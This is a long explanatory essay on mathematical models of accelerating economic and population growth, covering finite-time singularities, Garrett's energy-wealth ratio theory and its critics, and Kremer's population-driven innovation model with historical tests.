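If η starts above its limit, it falls. With the same η_tech, a 3% rate of return would fall towards 2%. In the equation, a negative b limits the growth rate but not wealth itself, which at 2% a year still doubles every 35 years forever.

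### What an infinity in a model means

Population and output cannot be infinite on a finite planet, so a model with a finite-time singularity must fail before the date of that singularity. The formula may still produce numbers for later dates, but they are meaningless. In the example with B = 1, C/C₀ = 1/(1 − t/100), which gives −1 for year 200. According to the NYU notes, the solution exists only up to the singularity, so the formula no longer represents it after that.

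Some economists reject the whole model because it reaches infinity. Robert Solow, whose growth model became the standard one, joked that a quantity that will eventually exceed any bound is different from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas." Davidson also lists infinite output among the objections to such models.

Roodman replies that equations can be accurate within a certain range and wrong outside it. He compares them with pre-Einstein physics, which works well at everyday speeds and fails near the speed of light. On this view, the infinity shows that the model has left out something that did not matter when growth was slow. Johansen and Sornette similarly call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that signal a change of regime, such as a material's passage from one phase to another. They expect the limited size of a real system to round off the approach to the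 singularity. In their data, population growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years (4% of the period they studied) before their fitted singularity.

I think Roodman is right that a false prediction about year 100 does not refute a model's account of year 50, but we can't tell from his reply when the model stops working.

In the hyperbolic example, growth is 10% a year in year 90, 100% in year 99 and 1,000% about eleven months later. The equations could stop being accurate at any of these points, or well before the first, and only knowledge of the real economy can narrow down when.

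### Delays

In the equations, every addition to wealth speeds up growth immediately, but in practice people take years to learn about an invention, build the factories and train the workers.

Suppose that the growth rate depends on wealth as it was 20 years ago, with B = 1:

η(t) = η₀ C(t − 20)/C₀,

and that wealth was constant at C₀ before the start. For the first 20 years, the growth rate is stuck at 1%, so wealth multiplies by only 1.22. During the next 20 years, the growth rate depends on the wealth of the first 20, which is finite, so wealth stays finite again. The same argument applies to every later period. Since each step takes a full 20 years, infinitely many steps take forever, and wealth never becomes infinite.

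| Year | C/C₀, no delay | η (% a year) | C/C₀, 20-year delay | η (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 120 | – | – | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| 140 | – | – | 34 | 9.3 |
| 160 | – | – | 1,200 | 34 |

With the delay, growth still accelerates but no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. By year 180 the growth rate is almost 1,200% a year. Polyanin, Sorokin and Zhurov (2024), in *Delay Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, solved the same equation numerically with delays equivalent to 10 and 50 years here and found no singularity in either case.

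Roodman illustrates this with an economy that reinvests once per generation. Its output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and one more round by the same rule gives 1,764. Output multiplies by 4, then 9, then 49, but it is still finite after any number of generations.

A delay prevents growth from reaching infinity only if it covers the whole feedback. Polyanin and colleagues give a test for growth that depends on both present and past size, which is to hold the past value constant and check whether the solution of the remaining equation still reaches infinity. *A note on blow-up solutions for a scalar differential equation* (2022) proves a similar result. In the example above, holding past wealth constant leaves exponential growth, which is finite at every date. But if η depended on the product of the square roots of past and present wealth, the present part alone would give hyperbolic growth with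 B = 0.5, and wealth would again reach infinity at a finite date.

To keep growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, there must also be a minimum delay. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) studies growth that depends on a weighted total of the past, with the most recent moments counting most. When growth is proportional to this total raised to any power greater than one, the solution becomes infinite at a finite date, however quickly or slowly the weights decline. An average delay of 20 years therefore does not prevent this if some ideas take effect immediately.

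Nothing spreads instantly, so there is always some minimum delay, but it might be very short. A short delay makes little difference until doubling times shrink to about the same length. If the delay were one day, growth would follow the hyperbolic path almost all the way to the singularity.

### Resource limits

A limit on resources can end the acceleration of growth and keep it from reaching infinity. The usual way to represent such a limit is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − X/K, where X is a quantity such as population and K is the most that the environment can support. The factor is close to 1 when X is small and falls to zero as X approaches K.

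Suppose K is 100 times the starting value of X. With this factor added, growth in the hyperbolic example peaks at about 25% a year in year 103, and X reaches 99% of its ceiling by year 108. The double-exponential example reaches 99% in year 148. After that, X can grow by only about 1% more in either example, so the two paths stay nearly equal.

Growth need not approach a limit smoothly. Roodman gave a simulated economy natural resources that sunlight slowly renewed. The economy took off a thousand years earlier than it did without them, but production then used them up faster than they recovered, and output collapsed. Roodman does not treat the collapse as a forecast, because the simulated people never change their behaviour, for example by switching to cleaner energy. The simulation does show that a model can reproduce a long acceleration without implying that it will continue forever.

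The carrying capacity, K, may also rise. Farming, fertilizers and vaccines all increased the number of people the Earth could support. Johansen and Sornette derive their hyperbolic equation by assuming that K rises faster than population does, so the limit never slows growth. Under that assumption, population again reaches infinity in finite time. Whether resources end the acceleration therefore depends on how long innovation can keep raising K.

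## An energy-based account of innovation and its tests

Garrett explains innovation with a physical theory whose equations include no human decisions or policies. He treats civilization as a heat engine that grows when it takes in more energy than it needs to keep going. Innovation speeds up when people find fuel faster than they burn it or need less energy to obtain raw materials, and it slows down as civilization gets bigger.

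The theory accounts for both a long acceleration and its end, and a forecast based on data from the 1950s gets the later slowdown in world growth about right. The physics behind the theory has much weaker support. The central ratio of energy use to accumulated wealth was roughly stable from 1970 to 2019 but not before. Direct measurements of the supposed causes of innovation are also far too low after 1970.

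### Seven watts per thousand dollars

The theory starts from the claim that

a = λC,

where a is the world's primary energy use (the energy in coal, oil, wind and so on before anyone converts it), C is accumulated wealth and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is a constant. An adult needs most of each day's food to stay alive, and very little of it goes into gaining weight. Similarly, Garrett argues, most of the world's energy keeps people, roads and machines from earlier growth running.

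Since C grows by one year's GWP each year, the claim also implies that

GWP = (1/λ) da/dt.

So GWP should be proportional to the yearly increase in energy use rather than to energy use itself. The growth rate of energy use should equal η, the rate of return on C.

For 1970 to 2010, Garrett found an average λ of 7.1 ± 0.1 watts per thousand 2005 dollars. The ratio varied by only about 1% from year to year, although GWP more than tripled. His earlier figures show a little more drift, from 7.4 watts per thousand dollars in 1980 (9.6 terawatts supporting $1,303 trillion of wealth) to 7.0 watts in 2009 (16.1 terawatts supporting $2,290 trillion).

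Garrett and colleagues extended the series to 2019 and inverted the ratio, finding 5.50 ± 0.21 trillion 2019 dollars of wealth for each exajoule of energy used per year. This equals 5.8 watts per thousand dollars, which is lower than the earlier figure mainly because a 2019 dollar buys less than a 2005 dollar. Over the fifty years, energy use grew by a factor of 2.8, nearly the same as the factor of 2.7 for C.

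The ratio varied slightly. In 2019, C was $3,547 trillion and energy use was 609 exajoules, a ratio of 5.82. The growth factors imply a ratio of about 6.0 in 1970. Both values are above the quoted range, so the ratio must have dipped between those years.

Garrett and Grasselli (2026), in *Acceleration by climate change of global economic inflation*, still use the series that ends in 2019. Between 2000 and 2019, they report, energy use grew by 2.05% a year and C by 2.27%, so wealth per exajoule rose by about 0.2% a year. C has since reached roughly $4,100 trillion. Energy use would need to have reached about 700 exajoules in 2025 for wealth per exajoule to stay at its 2019 level, or about 745 for it to return to the fifty-year average. Energy use fell during the pandemic in 2020 while C kept rising, so reaching even the lower figure would have required unusually fast growth in energy use afterwards.

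### Why size slows growth

The second part of the theory explains how η changes. Let N be the amount of matter in civilization, including people, and R the energy reserves available to it. Energy and materials flow in across a boundary, much as water vapour reaches a growing snowflake. The flow depends on the boundary's area, which grows as N^(2/3), and on how steep the gradient across it is, which falls as N^(−1/3). Multiplying the two gives

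a ∝ R N^(1/3).

Energy use therefore rises more slowly than size. If N grows eightfold and reserves stay the same, energy use only doubles.

Some of this energy brings new matter into civilization. If each unit of matter takes an amount of energy e to extract and build in, and decay cancels a fraction δ of what comes in, then

dN/dt = (1 − δ) a/e.

With reserves fixed, energy use grows a third as fast as N, in percentage terms. Combining the two equations gives

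η = (1/3) d ln N/dt ∝ (1 − δ) R / (e N^(2/3)).

In the eightfold example, η falls to a quarter of its starting value. Garrett calls this a law of diminishing returns, in which each addition to a large network is a smaller fraction of the whole.

The innovation rate is the growth rate of η. Taking logarithms and differentiating turns N^(2/3) into −(2/3) d ln N/dt, which equals −2η because N grows at 3η. The other terms make up the rate of technological change, η_tech:

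innovation rate = η_tech − 2η.

η_tech has three parts:

- **Longevity.** η_tech rises when decay takes back less of what people build, for example when they build with steel instead of wood.
- **Net discovery of energy.** Reserves grow when people discover fuel faster than they use it. The contribution is discoveries minus consumption, divided by the size of the reserves.
- **Cheaper materials.** Diesel engines let miners and loggers extract far more per unit of energy than muscles did.

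On this account, a better machine counts as technological change, but it counts as innovation only if η_tech exceeds 2η, so that η rises.

The derivation has a gap, because it holds reserves fixed when it sets η equal to a third of the growth rate of N but lets them grow in η_tech. If energy use is proportional to R, growing reserves should also raise energy use directly. Garrett estimates that reserves grew by 3.6% a year between 1950 and 1970, when η averaged 1.0%. Taken literally, a ∝ R N^(1/3) would require N to shrink by almost 8% a year during the post-war boom.

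### Why the acceleration ends

If η_tech is constant, the innovation equation is the levelling-off case of the general equation for growth rates, with the solution

η(t) = (η_tech/2) / [1 + (G − 1) e^(−η_tech t)], where G = η_tech/(2η₀).

As in the earlier example, if η starts below η_tech/2, it rises to that limit while GWP growth falls to it. If η_tech is 5% a year, the limit is 2.5% a year and the early rise has a characteristic time of 20 years.

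Steady technological change therefore produces only a temporary acceleration. To keep the innovation rate at a constant ν forever, η_tech would have to equal ν + 2η, which rises without limit as η grows. On this double-exponential path, people would have to find energy, save materials or make things last at an ever-increasing percentage rate.

### A slope of −2

If η_tech was roughly constant after 1950, a plot of the innovation rate against η should be a straight line with a slope of −2. For 1950 to 2010, Garrett found a slope of −2.54 ± 0.54, which puts the predicted −2 at the edge of the 95% range. The intercept, which is his estimate of η_tech, was about 6% a year. Garrett suggests that the line is steeper than predicted because η_tech was slowly declining.

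The result is less informative than it looks. The innovation rate is defined as GWP growth minus η, so perfectly steady GWP growth would give a slope of −1. A slope of −2.54 means GWP growth fell by about one and a half percentage points for each point that η rose. World growth slowed after the post-war boom while η was still rising towards it. The oil shocks, the end of post-war rebuilding or slower population growth could each have steepened the slope, whether or not Garrett's physics is right.

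The fit also covers only one rise and fall in the innovation rate. Andrew Jarvis, a referee of the paper, raised this objection in the exchange published as *Interactive comment on "Long-run evolution of the global economy"* (Garrett, 2015). Garrett accepted that the period could be seen as one wave of innovation, but replied that growth itself goes back thousands of years and that economists would call several decades the long run.

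### The 1960 hindcast

A hindcast is a forecast of something that has already happened, made with only earlier data. Garrett imagined a forecaster in 1960 who knew that η had averaged 0.9% and the innovation rate 3.3% over the previous decade. The equation gives an η_tech of 3.3 + 2 × 0.9, or 5.1% a year. Starting from an η of 1.0% in 1960 and keeping η_tech constant, the forecaster could have calculated growth for the next fifty years.

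Garrett compared the results with persistence, a benchmark in which the rates of the 1950s continue. His skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the hindcast's error to the benchmark's error, so a perfect hindcast scores 100% and one that only matches the benchmark scores zero.

| | Persistence (% a year) | Hindcast (% a year) | Observed, 2000–2010 (% a year) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of return η | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 88% |
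| Innovation rate | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% |
| GWP growth | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 91% |

Measured by the growth of energy use, which was 2.4% a year, the score for η is 96%.

However, the benchmark contradicts itself, because steady GWP growth of 4% a year would pull η up from 1% towards 4%. A forecaster who expected 4% growth to continue would have calculated a rising η from the definitions alone, without any physics:

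| Year | η observed (% a year) | Hindcast | Steady 4% GWP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1980 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1990 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| 2008 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.78 |

For the first twenty years, steady growth does at least as well as the hindcast. By 2005, steady growth gives an η of about 2.7%, which is off by 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 for Garrett's benchmark. Against this fairer benchmark, the rounded figures in his table give a skill score for η of about 79%, compared with 92% against his own. The score is closer to 70% using the unrounded error implied by his reported skill score of 88%. The benchmark for the innovation rate also falls, from 3.3% to 1.3%, because η has risen closer to the GWP growth rate.

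The score for GWP growth holds up, and it is the most interesting of the three. Someone using the equation in 1960 would have expected world growth to slow from about 4% a year to below 3% by the end of the century, and it did. The timing was less accurate, since the hindcast shows growth slowing immediately, to 3.8% by 1970, whereas the observed rate stayed between 4% and 5% until then.

One success from one starting date is limited evidence, and a forecast from 1895 does worse. η rose from about 0.22% in 1871 to 0.35% in 1895. That is an innovation rate of 1.9% a year, which gives an η_tech of 2.5%. With these numbers, a forecaster in 1895 would have expected GWP to grow about 1.7% a year in 1960. It actually grew 4% to 5%, so a forecast that growth would stay at the 2.2% of the previous decades would have been closer. The skill score is therefore about −20%, although the nineteenth-century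 figures are rough.

Garrett could fairly reply that a forecaster in 1895 had no way to know about the oil and gas discoveries to come. He warns that his hindcast worked partly because of a mid-century burst of discovery whose effect has nearly ended. He says future forecasts need an η_tech based on more than a fit to the past. But then the equation can forecast growth only as well as someone can forecast the causes of that growth.

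### Measuring the causes of innovation

Garrett also tried to measure η_tech directly. For energy, he combined the growth of oil reserves, gas reserves and coal production, weighted by how much of each fuel the world produced. He used production for coal because a coal seam, unlike an oil well, has no pressure to push the fuel out. For materials, he compared energy use with consumption of iron and steel, of copper, and of cement and wood. For longevity, he used changes in inflation, on the theory that rising prices reflect the decay of what people built earlier.

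The last column below shows the η_tech required for the equation to match the recorded η and innovation rate. All figures are percentages per year. Rounding may account for small differences between the parts and the totals.

| Period | Longevity | Energy reserves | Materials | Measured η_tech | Needed η_tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 1970–1990 | 0.2 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
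| 1990–2010 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

(A second table in the paper has 7.1% for the first period and 1.2% for the last.)

Garrett reports a measured average η_tech of 3.5% for the whole sixty years, about a third below the 5.1% that the equation implies. The three twenty-year figures average only 3.1%. He does not know whether the shortfall comes from poor data or from the theory. The shortfall is serious either way, because a constant η_tech of 3.5% would limit η to 1.75%, and η had already reached 2.24% by 2008.

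The equation fits the separate periods even worse. With the measured 0.8% from 1970 onwards and η starting at its recorded 1.37%, it predicts that η falls to 1.0% by 1990 and that GWP shrinks by about 7% over those twenty years. In reality, η rose to 1.93% and GWP nearly doubled.

Garrett's explanation is that new technologies take decades to spread, so the discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s were still driving growth much later. A constant η_tech would then work better than the measured one because it smooths out the burst. This is plausible, but his equation has no such delay, and adding one long enough to make the equation fit would be a further assumption that needs its own test. A delay also wouldn't remove the shortfall in the sixty-year average, unless even earlier discoveries made up the difference.

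The measurements are uncertain. Governments and companies sometimes have political reasons to misreport their reserves, and Garrett had to estimate inflation before 1970 from six rich countries. He also gave copper the same weight as steel, though the world uses far more steel. Better data might narrow the gap. For now, the direct evidence supports a burst of discovery after the war, but not the claim that it produced the later growth in the way Garrett's equation describes.

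### Is the ratio more than a coincidence?

The first published criticisms appeared in 2011 in the journal *Climatic Change*, alongside Garrett's original article on λ. Danny Cullenward and three co-authors wrote one, and Irene Scher and Jonathan Koomey wrote the other. Garrett says both groups wrongly claimed that he had derived λ from a correlation.

Garrett gives his side of the dispute in *Criticisms from Climatic Change* (2014). Cullenward and co-authors reported that they could not reproduce his results, and urged "humility and uncertainty" about long-range projections. Garrett says he later learned from emails that the lead author had not thought it worth trying to reproduce them. He says both critiques misread his theory in a way akin to confusing speed with acceleration, presumably because the theory links GWP to the increase in energy use, not its level. He also says the editors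 requested the critiques without telling him, published them without the normal peer review and refused to print a reply.

Garrett is right that a constant ratio is a stronger finding than a correlation. Energy use and GWP are also very closely correlated, yet Garrett and Grasselli find that GWP per unit of energy rose by 57% between 1970 and 2019. Wealth per unit of energy barely changed. A straight line fitted to C and energy use passes close to the origin, with an intercept of 1.9% of C in 2019, compared with 25% for the same fit to GWP.

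But any two quantities that grow at about the same rate keep a nearly constant ratio, whether or not one depends on the other. C is a running total, so it grows very smoothly. For the ratio to stay nearly constant over fifty years, energy use mostly just had to grow by around 2% a year on average too. Garrett compares λ to Planck's constant, which links the energy of a photon to its frequency. But physicists can test Planck's constant on any photon, whereas the evidence for λ comes from one world economy over half a century.

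Comparing the changes is a harder test. If the theory is right, GWP divided by the yearly increase in energy use should equal the same 5.50. Garrett and colleagues found 5.9 ± 2.2, using ten-year averages. The central value is close to the prediction, but the margin of error is more than a third of that value. They accept that the relationship can't explain single years, such as those with recessions.

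Jarvis asked the more basic question of why today's energy flows should depend on all past output instead of today's output. Garrett's example was an empty house with its utilities turned off, which still has value. Jarvis pointed out that such a house supports no energy flows, so on Garrett's physical definition its value should drop sharply. Garrett revised the passage and conceded that part of the value may be psychological.

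### The ratio before 1970

Garrett's statistics suggest that λ was not constant before 1970. According to the figures he used to measure η_tech, the world produced an average of 154 exajoules of oil, gas and coal a year between 1950 and 1970, and 310 between 1970 and 1990. Production doubled, while average C, calculated from his values of η, rose by only about 30%.

For the ratio to hold, wood, water power and other non-fossil sources would have had to supply at least 80 exajoules a year in the earlier period, more than half as much as all fossil fuels combined.

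Jarvis had noticed the same problem in energy statistics. He told Garrett that the growth rate of energy use, which should equal η, looked nothing like Garrett's η and much more like GWP growth. Garrett replied that Jarvis's data left out renewable sources such as wind. This could help explain the gap, but only if there was a very large amount of uncounted energy that stopped growing, or shrank, just as good statistics began.

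The mismatch weakens the innovation equation too, because Garrett uses a = λC to turn a physical growth rate into an economic one. His 1960 hindcast takes its starting numbers from the 1950s, when the two rates seem to have been far apart. The hindcast can still describe C and GWP, but its success is weak evidence for the physics.

Applied to earlier periods, a constant ratio gives absurd results. Hanley points out that the data published with *Lotka's wheel* put energy use in the year 1 at 46 exajoules, a level the world reached in about 1902. That is about 6,500 watts for each of the 226 million people in the same data, compared with an average of 2,400 in 2019. Hanley's own estimate, based on the work of Ian Morris, is 5.5 exajoules, or about 770 watts per person. He finds that wealth per unit of energy fell from around 1700 until 1970 and has risen since, so the years Garrett studied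 lie around a temporary low point.

### Hanley's objection to a constant λ

Hanley also argues that λ could not be constant even in principle. The world has more than 359 million companies, which vary widely in how efficiently they use energy and constantly change their products and machines. He says λ must be an average over all of them and must change as they do.

This argument is about a different quantity, because Hanley defines λ as energy use divided by one year's GWP, while Garrett divides energy use by the GWP of all past years. Garrett agrees that energy per dollar of annual output changes. In his theory it equals λ/η, so it has to fall whenever η rises. Showing that factories have become more efficient therefore doesn't refute him. But the accounting doesn't guarantee that energy divided by C stays constant. Only the data can show whether it does, so Hanley's evidence on the ratio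 is more important than his argument about companies.

Hanley also says that the ratio rose after 1970, even when he uses Garrett's GWP figures. But in that calculation he added up GWP from the year 1 and left out the starting value for earlier production. The starting value makes up about 18% of C in 1970 and less than 7% in 2019, so omitting it lowers the early ratios most. That turns a fall of about 4% over the fifty years into a rise of about 10%. When Hanley uses Garrett's own series for C, the ratio is nearly flat.

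The ratio's flatness depends partly on a guess about ancient output. Doubling the starting value would make the ratio fall by about 13% over the fifty years. This fall is much smaller than the 57% rise in GWP per unit of energy, but much larger than the quoted margin of about 4%.

Garrett and Hanley argued over the data in the open review of an earlier manuscript, *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'* (Hanley, 2025). Garrett, a referee, objected to Hanley's currency conversions. Hanley replied that the disagreement before 1970 remained even with Garrett's own GWP figures, since it comes mainly from the energy data. Jarvis questioned adding up such uncertain estimates over two thousand years, and Garrett answered that more than two thirds of the growth in C has happened since 1970. A third commenter, Blair Fix, doubted that GWP data could settle the matter, because there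 are many ways to adjust for prices and no clearly correct one. Fix nevertheless recommended publication after revisions. The journal rejected the manuscript, partly because it was hard to follow, and invited Hanley to submit a substantially revised version.

### Zero growth, inflation and decay

If GWP is proportional to the increase in energy use, then GWP must be zero when energy use stops growing. Garrett and colleagues accept this conclusion. People would still work and trade, they say, but very high inflation would wipe out the real value of what they produced.

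Hanley checked this against the record. World energy use has stagnated or fallen in several years, including a run of them in the early 1980s, but he found no sign of runaway inflation, and world output did not fall to zero. Garrett and colleagues can reply that their theory applies only to averages over a decade or so. In that case these years don't contradict the theory, but its most startling prediction has never been properly tested, because energy use has not stood still for a whole decade in the period they study.

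Garrett also needs inflation to answer Jarvis, who complained that C ignores decay because it is a sum that never loses anything. He argues that the figures already account for decay, because statisticians subtract inflation when they calculate real GWP. Garrett and Grasselli develop this idea and estimate that accumulated wealth decays by only 0.076% a year, at which rate half of it would disappear in about 910 years. They take the slow rate as a sign that language, science and culture are very durable.

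In the paper's public review, Tommi Ekholm called its definition of wealth (C) absurd because it includes everything people have ever consumed. He added that by definition C can only rise, so a term for its decay contradicts the definition. One anonymous referee recommended rejection, mainly on the grounds that the paper was nearly impossible to follow and did not compare its results with observations. Garrett and Grasselli maintain that C adds up only real output, and that the decay term corrects nominal output to real output.

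That answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that inflation measures decay. Prices can rise because a government prints money, even if every bridge and library is in perfect condition. Under Garrett and Grasselli's formula, if the inflation rate tripled while real growth stayed the same, the decay rate of the world's accumulated wealth would also roughly triple.

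## How larger populations speed up innovation

Most economists who study the long acceleration start with people and their ideas, whereas Garrett's equations leave out human decisions. A larger population comes up with more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. Whether this loop makes modeled output infinite at a finite date depends on how strongly population responds to better technology and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

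The feedback loop between population and innovation fits world population growth up to about 1960 fairly well. It is much less useful for explaining why industry began in Britain, or why people eventually became richer instead of just more numerous.

### Four assumptions

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) contains the best-known version of the loop. Kremer assumes that everyone can use the same idea at the same time, that more people have more ideas, that better technology feeds more people, and that income per person stays about the same.

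Economists call ideas non-rival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Many farmers can use the same plough design, for example, though only one can use a particular plough at a time. Davidson explains that a country can double its output by doubling its factories and workers, because the new factories can use the existing designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

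Kremer assumes each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, adds that large societies also have more demand for inventions, more specialists and more exchange between them.

Crowding makes people poorer, which may reduce their chance of inventing something. But if land accounts for a third of output, extra people would slow innovation only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. This effect also matters less over long periods, because population mostly grew in response to better technology, so income stayed about the same.

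Income per person stays about the same because, as Malthus argued, population growth uses up any gain. It settles at the level where births and deaths balance, which can be above bare subsistence.

The evidence for flat incomes is decent. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) cites estimates that English real wages were about the same in 1800 as in 1300, and that Chinese wages were lower in the late eighteenth century than in the first. The potato let Ireland's population grow greatly in the century before the Great Famine without raising living standards. If Malthus was right, places with better technology should have been more crowded but no richer. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this by comparing countries, and Galor lists it among a dozen studies that support the Malthusian account.

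In *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, Mokyr and Voth (2009) find little support for the strict Malthusian model, in which wages never leave subsistence. After the Black Death killed a third to a half of Europeans, English living standards rose to a level they did not reach again until the nineteenth century. But the feedback loop between population and innovation only requires income to change much less than population. In Roodman's figures, income per person rose by 78% between 10,000 BCE and 1820, while population grew 260-fold.

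### Deriving the acceleration

Let N be population, A the level of technology and Y total output. With a fixed amount of land,

Y = A N^α,

where α is less than 1 because each extra worker has less land to work with. Income per person is then A N^(α−1). If it stays constant, population must rise as

N ∝ A^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 2/3, for example, technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology.

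For research, Kremer uses an equation proposed by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ A^φ N^λ.

Here θ measures how productive each person is at research. The exponent λ (unrelated to Garrett's λ) is 1 if twice as many people find twice as many ideas, less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and more than 1 if they help each other enough. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further research. If φ is 1, a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, research has diminishing returns, so each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

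Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g = θ A^(φ−1) N^λ. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d ln g/dt = λ (d ln N/dt) − (1 − φ) g,

and since population grows at g/(1 − α),

d ln g/dt = [λ/(1 − α) − (1 − φ)] g.

This is the general equation for growth rates with a = 0 and

b = λ/(1 − α) − (1 − φ).

The term λ/(1 − α) is the boost to research from the extra people that better technology supports, and 1 − φ is the drag from diminishing returns. If the boost exceeds the drag, b is positive and growth is hyperbolic.

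Population and output both grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Their b is therefore 1 − α times the b for technology, or λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ), and always has the same sign. Population's growth rate is proportional to population raised to this power, so when the power is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

### A case on each side of the line

Kremer estimated φ and λ from two facts. Population growth had historically been about proportional to population, so λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ) should be about 1. In modern rich economies, technology improved by about 2% a year while population grew by 1%, which in the same research equation requires λ/(1 − φ) to be 2. With α = 2/3, the solution is φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2, so

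b = 1.2/(1/3) − 0.6 = 3.

For a case on the other side, take the much lower φ of −2.1 that, according to Davidson, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues derived from modern American data with λ = 1. With the same α,

b = 1/(1/3) − 3.1 = −0.1.

The table follows a population that starts out growing at the farming-era rate of 0.1% a year.

| | φ = 0.4, λ = 1.2 | φ = −2.1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
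| b for technology | 3 | −0.1 |
| b for population | 1 | −0.03 |
| First doubling (years) | 500 | 701 |
| Second doubling (years) | 250 | 718 |
| Third doubling (years) | 125 | 734 |
| Population after 1,000 years | infinite | 2.7 times the start |

In the second case, growth slows so gradually that after a thousand years it has only fallen to 0.097% a year.

That case is also close to the threshold for hyperbolic growth. It assumes that land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a high estimate because landlords usually took less than half the crop and even poor economies produced more than crops. If land's share is 10%, b rises to 10 − 3.1, or 6.9, and growth is strongly hyperbolic even with the low φ. A modern estimate of φ also may not apply to the distant past. Jones chose 0.5 as the best fit to the past ten thousand years. As long as population responds to technology,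 diminishing returns to research have to be very steep to prevent hyperbolic growth.

The equations also make population growth proportional to population if technology accelerates without any help from population, with λ = 0 and φ = 4. Each doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight, but Kremer points out that nothing like this happened when technology doubled after the Second World War.

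He did not expect population to become infinite either. In a fuller version of his model, population takes time to respond to higher income. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income rises. At high incomes, birth rates fall and population growth slows.

### Ronald Lee's earlier model

Kremer credits the economist and demographer Ronald Lee with a similar model, published in 1988. Lee combined Malthus's theory with Ester Boserup's argument that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer doubts that hardship drove innovation, because incomes and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history.

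The two models also have different mathematical consequences. As Davidson sets out, Lee made the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of population:

g = δ ln N.

If income stays constant, differentiating gives

d ln g/dt = δ/(1 − α),

which is the general equation with a positive a and b equal to zero. Growth is therefore double-exponential, with no singularity. Lee actually let population respond to income with a lag, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because his equations are linear in the logarithms of technology and population, and the solutions of such equations never become infinite at a finite date.

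Models with nearly the same assumptions about people and ideas can differ on whether growth leads to a singularity. The historical estimates favour Kremer's equation, in which the population growth rate is proportional to population. In his data, population growth rose from 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BCE, when there were 4 million people, to 2.0% in the 1960s, when there were 3 billion. If growth had risen in a straight line with the logarithm of population, it would have been about 1.4% a year in the sixteenth century. The estimated rate is 0.25%, close to the roughly 0.22% given by proportional growth.

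### Population growth and population size

Kremer tested his prediction on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990 by comparing population at the start of each period with its growth rate over the period. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted growth rate for a population of zero was almost exactly zero, as the simple model requires. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight.

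For 1930, when the world had 2 billion people, the formula gives growth of 1.04% a year, close to the 1.08% in the data. For 1980, it gives 2.3%, but the actual rate was 1.8%.

He got similar results from three other sets of population estimates and from the years after 200 BCE alone. He also let growth depend on any power of population, instead of assuming it was proportional to population. The best-fitting power was between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the method, though he advises taking these estimates "with a grain of salt". A singularity depends on how far the power is above zero, and all of the estimates are far above it.

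Population growth was already accelerating before the industrial era. It averaged less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% between the year 1 and 1600. However, the early figures are largely guesswork, so those rates are rough.

These results are strong evidence against a constant growth rate but weaker evidence that population caused the acceleration. Kremer concedes that a variable that grows exponentially with calendar time can make population redundant in the regression, but argues that few economic variables grew that way over the period. Still, a growth rate that rises exponentially with time never becomes infinite, so the regression alone cannot rule out growth that stays finite at every date.

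Even if large populations caused faster growth, new ideas may not have been the reason. Mokyr and Voth note that denser populations can support more specialized workers and better transport links, which raise output even without new inventions.

### Five regions cut off by rising seas

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded several land bridges. This cut off nearly all contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster over the following millennia. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

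The predicted densities below come from his simple model. He assumed that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the research productivity that made the predicted density match the actual one for the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Predicted | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) | the most advanced |
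| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | hunting and gathering, without those tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | – | inhabitants died out |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

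Those odds overstate the strength of the evidence. A larger region has more kinds of plants and animals as well as more people. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have started with better species for farming than Australia, which might explain the gap between them without any effect of population on ideas. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the larger region would do better under either one.

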